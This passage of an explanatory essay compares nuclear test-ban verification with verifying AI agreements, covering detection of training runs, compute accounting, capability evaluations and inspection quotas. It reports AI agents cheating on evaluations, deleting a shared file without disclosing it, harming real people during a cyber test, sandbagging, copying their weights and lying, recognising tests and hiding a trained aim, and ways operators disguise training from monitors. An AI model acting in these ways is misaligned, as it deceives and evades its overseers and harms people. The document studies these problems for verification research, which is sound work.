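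In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm in a whole site's power supply. They simulated five-minute recordings in which the main job was either training or inference, with smaller training jobs in the background. Every training step has to wait for the slowest chip, so the rhythm wanders. Moderate wandering reduced the detection rate of a test for one fixed frequency from 98 to 23 percent. They then used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that divides the recording into 16-second frames, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame, and finds the strongest path from frame to frame, with a penalty for each jump in frequency. This method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter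 needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute recording, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the recordings. They compare each one with 5,000 simulated recordings from innocent sites and find the share, *p*, that look at least as much like training. The recording scores 1/(2√*p*), which is 5 when *p* is 0.01 and about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5. At an innocent site the scores average one. The monitor multiplies successive scores and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If the recordings are independent, the chance that an innocent site ever sets off an alarm is at most one in 1,000, however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated innocent days, the researchers got three false alarms.

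They also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step evaded detection for long, and its most effective form hid 13 percent of runs for a whole day. In a small experiment on a real chip, the same variation increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 percent.

All the power recordings were simulated, because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary, and nobody has checked the inference half of the simulation against real data. Legitimate work, such as a company running a large batch of queries, can also produce a rhythmic signal. A more basic problem for a compute threshold is that the rhythm of training, unlike a seismic signal, doesn't indicate the size of the run. Kimpson and colleagues note that total energy use puts only a weak bound on the amount of computation if the operator is cheating.

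Measurements on real hardware come from much closer to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because it causes a short dip in power.

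They then recorded training under four disguises and tested the classifier on each after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model, for the fourth, which mixed small weight updates into a stream of inference. When they added a rule that searches for the dip in power, detection rose to at least 98 percent. But they wrote that rule after seeing this disguise succeed, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the method would detect disguises that nobody has tried yet. Monitors using the method across a data centre would need physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site.

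Chips also have built-in counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and wrongly labelled about 3 percent of the other work as training. If that rate held in a cluster of 100,000 chips that were doing no training, the classifier would flag about 3,000 of them at any moment, so a monitor would have to look for many chips flagged together.

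Over five rounds, the researchers invented disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. A classifier trained only on undisguised work missed some disguises every time. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's workings and escaped detection in up to 94 percent of cases. After retraining on some of these attacks, the classifier caught 43 to 87 percent of cases that used other attacks it had not seen. When the AI training was spread over several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of cases. That is encouraging because large runs use thousands of chips, but the experiments used no more than eight.

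These results assume that the counter readings are genuine. At present the operator's own software delivers them, so the operator could forge readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that their classifier moves the difficulty from recognising training to securing the hardware.

### From a known cluster to "no large run took place here"

Suppose that inspectors know of a cluster of 100,000 chips and that an agreement forbids training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report runs above that threshold to the government. Nobody can prove directly that a forbidden run did not happen, so the inspectors have to show that the chips were too busy with other work, a method called compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart describe versions of this method, as do Baker and colleagues. The figures below are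 illustrative.

1. Count the chips. Inspectors establish how many there are and what each can do. Assume a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip.
2. Calculate what a violation would need. Training commonly achieves about half the theoretical maximum, so a chip performs about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in an hour. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then take about 56 million chip-hours. The cluster supplies 876 million chip-hours a year, so the monitor must account for about 94 percent of them. A careful monitor would assume a more efficient violator and demand more.
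3. Collect declarations. The operator logs every job with its code and data, and for training also the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. The log has to be kept so that the monitor can check it without carrying off its secrets.
4. Recompute a sample. On computers that both sides trust, the monitor starts from a randomly chosen checkpoint, repeats the declared training and sees whether it arrives at the next one. For inference, the monitor reruns a sample of the inputs.
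5. Check the total. Power meters show how many hours the chips were active, and network taps, which are devices that copy some of the traffic between chips, can reveal jobs missing from the log.
6. Compare what is left with what a violation needs. The monitor treats unexplained hours as possible training, unless the tests for telling training from inference rule it out. If fewer than 56 million chip-hours remain, no run above the threshold took place on this cluster alone.

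The monitor also has to add up the unexplained hours at every known site, because one training run can be split across several clusters. The total does not include undeclared clusters.

Random sampling makes the fourth step practical. If a fraction *f* of the logged work is false, and every check of a false entry exposes it, then *n* random checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An operator hiding a run of 56 million chip-hours in this cluster's log would have to falsify about 6.3 percent of it. Forty-six checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry.

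Some checks would probably fail to expose a false entry. The same training code can give slightly different results on different chips, or even when run twice on the same chips, so the monitor must tolerate small discrepancies. An operator might also design data or code to make a false record reproducible. Baker and colleagues list possible defences, such as making the operator use the training data in a verifiably random order, or testing whether each saved model has memorized the data it was supposedly just trained on. Researchers have tried these defences only in limited experiments.

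The fifth step is also hard. A chip's useful output can range from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of its maximum, depending on the work, so power readings alone are a poor guide to how much it has computed. A single network tap can fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less, so it can keep only a sample of the traffic. Tapping the fastest links, which connect individual chips, would require changes to proprietary equipment. There is also no method yet for showing from the captured data that a cluster ran only the declared program.

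For a site that is supposed to run only inference, a cruder and perhaps better option is to limit the connections between its chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A slow connection can carry text, but it can't efficiently carry the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange during training. The monitor would need to inspect the wiring but not the code.

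Attestation, a signed record of the code and data behind a model, could replace much of this work. It would be more precise than anything a monitor could infer from outside, but the signature can be trusted only if the chip is secure. Baker and colleagues report 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. If the chips now in use proved unsuitable, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

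Two groups are now testing parts of this procedure on real equipment. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs racks of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to defeat, and that team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo's account of the two projects includes no results, so the best measurements so far come from the separate tests for recognising training.

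### What researchers think is feasible

The Oxford Martin report concludes that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Harack and colleagues envisage verification using purpose-built monitoring devices in data centres and a computing facility that both sides have checked and can use to analyse confidential data. They reach this conclusion under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover that work too.

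Baker and colleagues organise the problem into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement without the others.

- Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and external sensors such as power meters.
- Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

With little preparation, states could start using the methods that depend on people, though nobody knows how well they would work. A secret is harder to keep when more people know it, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. But as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a training run is for. The technical methods can probably be circumvented until research has progressed much further.

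Scher and Thiergart consider three goals: locating the chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that an evaluation was run on the right model. They think inspectors could start on the first immediately. They consider the second difficult, and the third depends partly on the immature science of evaluation. Most of the methods they discuss need years of research, although they believe engineers could design and test one kind of monitoring device for existing chips in under two years. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 update, adds that today's specialised inference chips do not achieve the second goal, because a determined state might still be able to train models on them.

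Scher and Thiergart are nevertheless fairly optimistic about an agreement that is needed soon, because they expect physical access to make up for missing technology. The Oxford report is more pessimistic about the present, mainly because it assumes that states will want to protect their most sensitive sites. The two reports differ more about how much physical access governments will allow than about the technology.

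These studies are also less independent than they look. Aaron Scher, who worked on the MIRI report, and Miles Brundage, who worked on the six-layers study, both co-wrote the Oxford report. They also took part in the expert discussion behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, where estimates for building verification into hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

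### A threshold that moves

A compute threshold, like a seismic magnitude threshold, uses a measurable quantity as a proxy for something governments care about. Magnitude was a proxy for an explosion's yield, but the yield that a given magnitude implied depended on the surrounding rock. Similarly, how well the number of operations used in training indicates dangerous capabilities depends on the quality of the algorithms.

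Algorithms keep improving, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of performance. Anson Ho and others, whom Baker and colleagues cite, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If a capability needs *C* operations today and the halving time is *h* months, then after *t* months it needs *C* × 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>. Suppose a dangerous capability now requires exactly 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the threshold is set there.

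| Halving time | Reduction over two years | Operations then needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | about 3 times | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 8 months | 8 times | 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 5 months | about 28 times | 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

On the central estimate, a developer could reach the same capability two years later with an eighth of the permitted compute. The estimate is based on language models released up to 2023, and the pace of improvement may have changed since.

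Lowering the threshold to keep up makes the accounting much harder. In the cluster of 100,000 chips, a violation would now take about 7 million chip-hours, less than 1 percent of the year's total. The monitor would have to account for more than 99 percent of the cluster's time and make about 380 random checks instead of 46. Many smaller sites would also become able to violate the limit.

The estimated yield of a magnitude 4.75 explosion fell by almost the same factor, from about 19 kilotons in the American estimate of 1960 to about 2.5 at Semipalatinsk by the formula of 1992. That revision took three decades, however, and came from better knowledge of the rock, so the estimate remained stable once seismologists had calibrated the test site. Better measurement cannot settle the compute threshold in the same way, because the relation between compute and capability is itself changing. The magnitude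 limit was also stricter than the people who proposed it realised, whereas a fixed compute limit becomes more permissive every year.

A fixed threshold also covers more runs over time. The UN board estimates that the compute used to train leading models doubles roughly every six months, or grows sixteen-fold in two years. A threshold that only a few developers cross at first could soon apply to many whose models are no longer remarkable, while missing smaller runs that produce the capability it was meant to control. Baker and colleagues accept that no threshold can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see monitoring as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

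Just as the same seismic magnitude meant different yields at different test sites, the same amount of compute can give two developers models of different ability. If one developer has a better algorithm and keeps it secret, its rival cannot infer the model's ability from the number of training operations.

### Access, and capability without training

Distant stations keep recording after a government expels inspectors from a nuclear test site, but the evidence about what a data centre's chips are doing mostly stops if the government removes the meters and taps. The other parties could treat the removal as a sign of guilt, and Baker and colleagues suggest writing that into an agreement, but those parties would still not know what the chips had been doing.

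Even complete access would leave a second gap. Without changing a finished model's weights, a developer can get more out of it by letting it work longer on each problem, having it try many times and keeping the best answer, or running many copies together. An operator could truthfully declare all of this as inference and pass every check in the accounting procedure, while the system became able to do things it could not do when the threshold was set. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover inference, and also the further training developers give a model after its main run, which may fall far below any threshold.

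A limit on inference would be much more intrusive than one on training because it would affect the everyday use of AI by businesses and the public. Chip counts and power readings could still show how much computing a country has available for inference, but someone has to test a model to find out what it can do with that computing.

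## Testing whether a model or a design is dangerous

Once seismologists have identified an explosion and estimated its yield, they can answer most of the questions that a test ban raises. But an inspector who has confirmed a large training run knows only that a developer has built a model. Evaluators still have to find out what the model can do, which they call its capabilities, and what it tends to do when it has a choice, which they call its behaviour.

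### From a threat to a threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a harm that someone wants to prevent, such as an attacker using a model to break into a computer network, and ends with a decision about the model.

1. Describe the threat. Evaluators set out who the attacker is, which steps the attack requires, and where a model could supply skill that the attacker lacks.
2. Build tasks that stand in for those steps. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the cyber tests of the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Its evaluators hide a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer system. To reach it, the model has to do things like exploit security flaws or work out what a compiled program does.
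3. Get the best performance out of the model. Evaluators write prompts, supply tools such as a command line, and connect the model to a scaffold, a program that carries out its actions and returns the results. They also decide how many attempts it gets and how long each may last.
4. Score the attempts. A flag is easy to score, because the model either produces it or doesn't. For long research tasks METR, a non-profit evaluator, gives points for each milestone, so a model that fails the whole task can still show progress.
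5. Compare the score with a threshold. Several leading developers have policies under which some results would make a model too risky to release or to train further.

The last step requires the hardest judgement. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could prove that a model scores below a set threshold on a risk evaluation without showing that staying below it keeps anyone safe. The negotiators who proposed a limit of seismic magnitude 4.75 had a similar difficulty, but they could at least try to convert magnitude into kilotons.

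### Why a failed attempt proves little

A model that completes a task without cheating is able to do it, but a model that fails may still have the ability. The prompt may have been poor, the scaffold may have lacked a tool, or the model may have refused because its developer trained it to. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives an example from METR's tests of OpenAI's o1 model. METR expected its results to underestimate the model's abilities, because its agents had limited computing time and its staff had little time to improve the scaffold.

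Testers can also miss an ability by making too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time, ten independent attempts will all fail with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent. An attacker who can make 100 attempts and recognise a success has a better than 99 percent chance of getting at least one.

Evaluators treat a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. When seismologists detect no signal, they can usually put an upper limit on the size of any explosion they could have missed, as they did for India's two small tests in 1998. Evaluators can seldom set a similar limit on the ability a model might have despite failing a test.

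A passed test can also mislead. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of attempts on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the software that ran the test. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have overestimated the danger, although breaking into the test software may itself take skill.

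### What gaps in testing do

Bova and colleagues model what happens when evaluators test some levels of danger better than others. They place danger on a single scale and call an AI model's true level *y*<sub>t</sub>. Evaluators don't know this level, so they report *ŷ*, the highest level at which a test succeeded. Tests aimed above the true level always fail, so the estimate can only be right or too low.

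The quality of testing at each level is its sensitivity, *r*(*y*). In any thin slice of the scale below the true level, the chance that a test reveals the model's ability is *r*(*y*) times the width of the slice. For the estimate to come out at or below some level *y*, the tests in every slice between *y* and *y*<sub>t</sub> must miss. The probability of that is

P(*ŷ* ≤ *y*) = e<sup>−*S*</sup>,

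where *S* is the area under the sensitivity curve between *y* and *y*<sub>t</sub>. If sensitivity has the same value *k* everywhere, the chance of missing that a model has crossed a threshold *y*\* is e<sup>−*k*(*y*<sub>t</sub> − *y*\*)</sup>. The estimate then falls short of the truth by about 1/*k* on average, once the true level is well above zero.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. The table compares thorough testing (*k* = 2) with sparse testing (*k* = 0.5) and shows what happens if sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. These values reproduce the results Bova and colleagues report for their scenarios.

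| Testing | Chance of missing the crossing at true level 6 | Chance of missing it at true level 10 | Average underestimate at true level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough throughout | 14% | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Sparse throughout | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Thorough up to 6, then almost none | 14% | 9% | 3.6 |
| Sparse up to 6, then almost none | 61% | 41% | 4.6 |

If thorough testing stops at level 6, evaluators would on average put a level 10 model at about 6.4, so danger would seem to level off where the thorough testing stopped. If evaluators run no tests between 5 and 7, they can't discover the crossing until the true level passes 7, however good their other tests are.

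Gaps in testing also delay detection. If danger rises by one unit a year, thorough testing detects the crossing of the danger threshold after half a year on average. Sparse testing takes about a year and a half, even excluding the cases where it never detects the crossing.

Bova and colleagues expect competition to cause such gaps, because developers rushing to release a model have little reason to pay for tests of dangers that haven't appeared yet. Tests concentrated just ahead of today's models can fall behind if progress speeds up, while those concentrated at a distant threshold give no warning that models are approaching it. The researchers recommend dividing the money between the two and starting early, because a late start leaves less time to build the same tests and less information about the trend.

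Incidents during testing can also cause gaps. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had gone far outside their task during a cyber evaluation and taken action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its evaluation activity only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

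The model is only an illustration. It leaves out false alarms and puts every danger on one scale, and nobody has worked out the sensitivity of real evaluations from their published results. Still, it shows an important difference from seismology. A larger explosion is easier to detect with the same instruments, but a more dangerous AI model is easier to detect only if someone has already built tests for that higher level of danger.

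### Behaviour is a separate question

In a capability test, evaluators try to get the model's best performance, whereas in a behaviour test they give it an ordinary task with opportunities to misbehave. A very capable model might never attack a computer system unless asked to, while a weaker one might frequently break rules.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents, which means carrying out a task through a series of their own actions. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted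 a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The table gives some of the results. Its figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
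| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind's models differ from one another by a factor of almost eight. In its cyber tests, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not cheat more often. It concludes that the details of training have a large influence. If so, an inspector will learn little about a model's behaviour from its capability score or the amount of computation used to train it.

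*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. The argument has some support. According to InternetUA, Anthropic researchers found in August that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

But some apparent cheating comes from unclear rules. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that the test was of "your ability to play chess". In all 20 attempts, the model used a chess program to choose its moves and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, and the model did not use the program in any of five further attempts. The first result may have been partly a false alarm, though an unclear rule doesn't explain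 why the model didn't disclose the program.

Clear rules do not always prevent cheating either. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more often with a warning than without one.

Inspectors can't rely on asking a model whether it is dangerous. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

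### Recognising tests and hiding abilities

A nuclear device explodes the same way whether or not anyone is recording it, but a model might behave differently during a test. A low rate of cheating could therefore mean that the model is reliable or that it cheats less when something in its input suggests a test.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given a random test and a random piece of real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. The experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they act on this unprompted.

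There is also evidence that some models deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Bova and colleagues describe experiments by Apollo Research, another evaluator, on models from several developers. Apollo gave the models a goal and put them in situations where behaving honestly would make that goal harder to achieve. Some deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and some tried to copy their own weights elsewhere and then lied about it. The situations were artificial, but the results show that an evaluator can't assume a low score reflects what a model is able to do.

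In 2025 the UK institute tested whether auditors could catch sandbagging. One team prepared five models, training some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Tests based only on the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Further training worked better. After training on a single correct example of the task, the sandbagging models showed their full ability. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an auditor who treated improvement as proof of sandbagging would wrongly flag some of them.

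Auditors have had more success finding a hidden aim. Also in 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to write whatever the automatic scoring systems used in training would overrate, even where users would not want it, and to hide that it was doing so. They gave the model to four teams who did not know about the aim. Three teams, all with access to the weights and the training data, found it within three days. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it.

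The sample is small, with only four teams and one model, but the result matters for verification. A foreign inspector who could only question a model remotely would be in the same position as the team that failed. To do as well as the other teams, the inspector would need the material that a developer most wants to protect.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

Even a good test is useless if the owner submits one model for testing and runs another. Nuclear test bans didn't have this problem, because the explosion itself produces the seismic waves that monitors detect.

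An inspector could identify a model by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, and nobody has a practical way to construct different weights with the same code. The tests would run inside a protected area of a chip, using only software that both sides had approved. The chip would then sign a statement linking the hash to the test results. Later, the chips that serve customers would sign statements giving the hash of the weights they had loaded, and the inspector would compare it with the hash of the tested model. MIRI notes that this kind of check could catch an owner who submits a weaker model for evaluation. The inspector could also rerun a sample of real queries on the tested weights and see whether the answers match the originals.

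MIRI expects simple versions soon, but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a government determined to forge the statements. Developers also update their models often, and each update changes the hash. The parties would need a rule for which changes require a new evaluation, or evaluators would never finish.

The hash covers only the weights. An owner could connect the tested model to a better scaffold, or give it more time for each problem, and gain abilities the evaluators never saw. A model trained to underperform only under test conditions would also pass the identity check, since its weights would be the same in testing and deployment.

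### Forbidden designs and research

A rule might forbid a type of model or a line of research instead of a level of capability. Anyone who can read a model's code and weights can see its architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, but someone outside the data centre can't. A training method is harder to determine afterwards, because the finished weights are a poor record of it and the developer can delete the logs and saved checkpoints. When AI systems do the research themselves, they leave prompts, outputs and small experiments that look much like ordinary use.

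*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at MIRI, addresses this problem. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It also restricts research that would let developers achieve more within those limits, such as better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of training outside monitored sites, and improved AI chips. It cites an estimate that the transformer architecture, which today's language models use, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

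Most of the evidence would come from people. Inspectors would interview researchers who used to work on the forbidden subjects and track where they work now. The United States and China would place auditors inside high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers could get asylum. The drafters think this is possible because the number of people involved is small.

| Group | Drafters' estimate |
|---|---|
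| People critical to the most advanced models | probably hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | about 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | about 70,000 |
| Employees of the most relevant hardware companies | about 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | millions or tens of millions |

Inspectors could plausibly follow the first two groups, but they would probably have no file on someone in the last group who made a discovery.

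The draft also has one source of physical evidence. Inspectors would check that training runs in the monitored range use only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. This is the closest thing in the draft to a nuclear test, a step that is hard to skip.

However, researchers could do the early work without being monitored. The draft lets people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. The drafters calculate that these chips would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. A small team could therefore try one idea after another without entering the monitored range. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, but concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware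 could develop a different approach to AI.

Inspectors would also have to judge which research is forbidden, which a nuclear test ban rarely requires. The draft allows research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, and has an international body rule on doubtful cases. But a cheaper way to train a medical model might also work for a general one, and even its inventors may not know this.

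Interviews are the draft's main source of evidence, and they would provide less of it if automation left a project with few human researchers. The drafters say it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. In August 2025 they thought checking how models are used could wait, because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research very far. Developers have been releasing new models for more than a year since then. If that judgement no longer holds, inspectors would need to know what people are using models for. AI companies already screen for some dangerous uses, such as attempts to make biological weapons, but the drafters do not know how complete that screening is.

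### Few known cases to calibrate on

Seismologists had a physical theory of how an explosion differs from an earthquake. They could also eventually check their methods against hundreds of known explosions.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no equivalent to the objective measurements used in nuclear arms control. Their example is two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, which looked identical from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, and any trained expert could check the measurement against an objective standard. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand a model from its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think their methods yet give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

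Evaluators also have few confirmed cases on which to calibrate their tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and used some form of deception. Nobody wants to wait for cases of the gravest harms, such as a mass-casualty weapon made with a model's help.

Researchers can make some test cases themselves, as Anthropic did with its hidden-aim model and the UK institute did with its sandbagging models. Because they know the right answer, they can count how often auditors find it and how often auditors report a problem that isn't there. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) similarly plants shortcuts in a set of programming tasks, so that a computer can reliably record when a model cheats by taking one.

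Models deliberately built with a known fault are probably the best calibration available, but a model that acquires a hidden aim by accident may show different signs from one whose makers chose the fault. American seismologists had this problem even with real explosions, when they applied a formula derived from Nevada tests to Soviet ones.

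## On-site inspection: doubtful events and exposed secrets

When instruments can't identify an event, inspectors have to visit the site. In the test-ban talks of 1958, an event counted as doubtful if it was on land, shallow enough for a drill to reach, and too weak for the network to show whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Nearly all such events would be earthquakes. Even a country that never cheated would have some every year, and the more it had, the more inspections its rival wanted.

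### How many events were doubtful

The Conference of Experts expected its network to leave unidentified about 10 percent of the earthquakes that were as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Soviet delegates thought this meant 20 events a year, and the Americans thought 100.

The Nevada tests of October 1958 that weakened American confidence in this network were part of the HARDTACK II series. Only two of the series' eight underground explosions, Blanca and Logan, produced seismic data good enough for judging the network. American seismologists concluded that an explosion of a given yield produced a weaker signal than they had thought. Monitors would therefore have to distinguish such an explosion from smaller earthquakes, which are much more common. In January 1959 the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told the Soviet side that the number of comparable earthquakes might be 10 to 15 times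 higher than the experts had estimated. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, then gave Congress new figures for doubtful events, which Richards and Zavales list alongside earlier and later ones.

| Date | Area | Size of event | Doubtful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958, Conference of Experts | worldwide | equivalent to 5 kt | 20 to 100 |
| 1959, Romney | worldwide | equivalent to 5 kt | 700 to 3,000 |
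| 1959, Romney | USSR and China | equivalent to 5 kt | 100 to 500 |
| 1962, American estimate | USSR | magnitude 4.75 and above | 10 to 15 |
| Early 1970s, with hindsight | USSR and China | equivalent to 5 kt | about zero |

The number fell from Romney's hundreds to the 10 to 15 of 1962 partly because the two estimates count different things. The later one leaves out China and covers only larger events, since American experts then took magnitude 4.75 to mean about 20 kilotons. The first and last estimates for the USSR and China cover the same area and yield, and the problem of doubtful events almost disappeared between them.

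Romney had to combine several uncertain numbers, and the errors all raised the total. He estimated that the world has about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above each year, but seismologists now count about 7,500. He expected a dense network to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, which was about one unit too high. He also used the 1960 American formula for converting yield into magnitude, which gives a 5-kiloton explosion a magnitude of about 4.4. The later formula for Semipalatinsk gives the same explosion a magnitude of about 5.0, and far fewer earthquakes are that strong.

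Project Vela, the American research programme, corrected some of this before the treaty. Earlier estimates of shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union rested on records from 1932 and 1936. Better data lowered the estimated annual number above magnitude 4.75 from 100 to about 40, and the number above magnitude 4.0 from 600 to 170. Comparing surface waves with body waves eventually removed most of the doubt, but this method came too late for the negotiators.

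### What a quota of inspections could catch

In February 1960 the United States proposed a fixed annual quota of inspections, probably 30 percent of the unidentified events. American officials thought this would come to about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which implies about 67 unidentified events. They considered the quota enough to deter cheating.

Suppose the sensors record a hidden test as one more doubtful event, inspectors choose sites at random, and a visit to the right site always exposes the test. If inspectors visit a fraction *f* of the doubtful events, they catch a single hidden test with probability *f*. They catch at least one of *k* tests, held in separate years, with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For *f* = 0.3 and five tests, that is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.83.

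| Doubtful events a year | Inspections a year | Chance of catching one hidden test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 20 | 30% | 83% |
| 67 | 3 | 4% | 20% |
| 15 | 7 | 47% | 96% |
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 99.8% |
| 15 | 3 | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 83% |

Better sensors made each inspection more useful by reducing the number of doubtful events. Three inspections would have been almost useless against 67 doubtful events, but against ten they would have given the same protection as the 20 inspections Washington had asked for in 1960. On these assumptions, the Soviet offer of three in 1963 came close to meeting the original American standard, and the American demand for seven went well beyond it.

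The United States reduced its demand as the estimates fell. It still wanted 20 inspections a year in 1961, but by the end of 1962 President Kennedy was asking for 8 to 10. The Soviet Union proposed three inspections in 1961, rejected any inspections for much of 1962, and then returned to two or three.

Real inspectors would have chosen sites better than chance, because some doubtful events look more suspicious than others. But they might not always have found proof at the right site. If they found it only half the time, a 30 percent quota would catch a single test with probability 0.15 and at least one of five with probability 0.56. Inspections also cannot catch a test that the sensors never record.

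### Vetoes, triggers and spies

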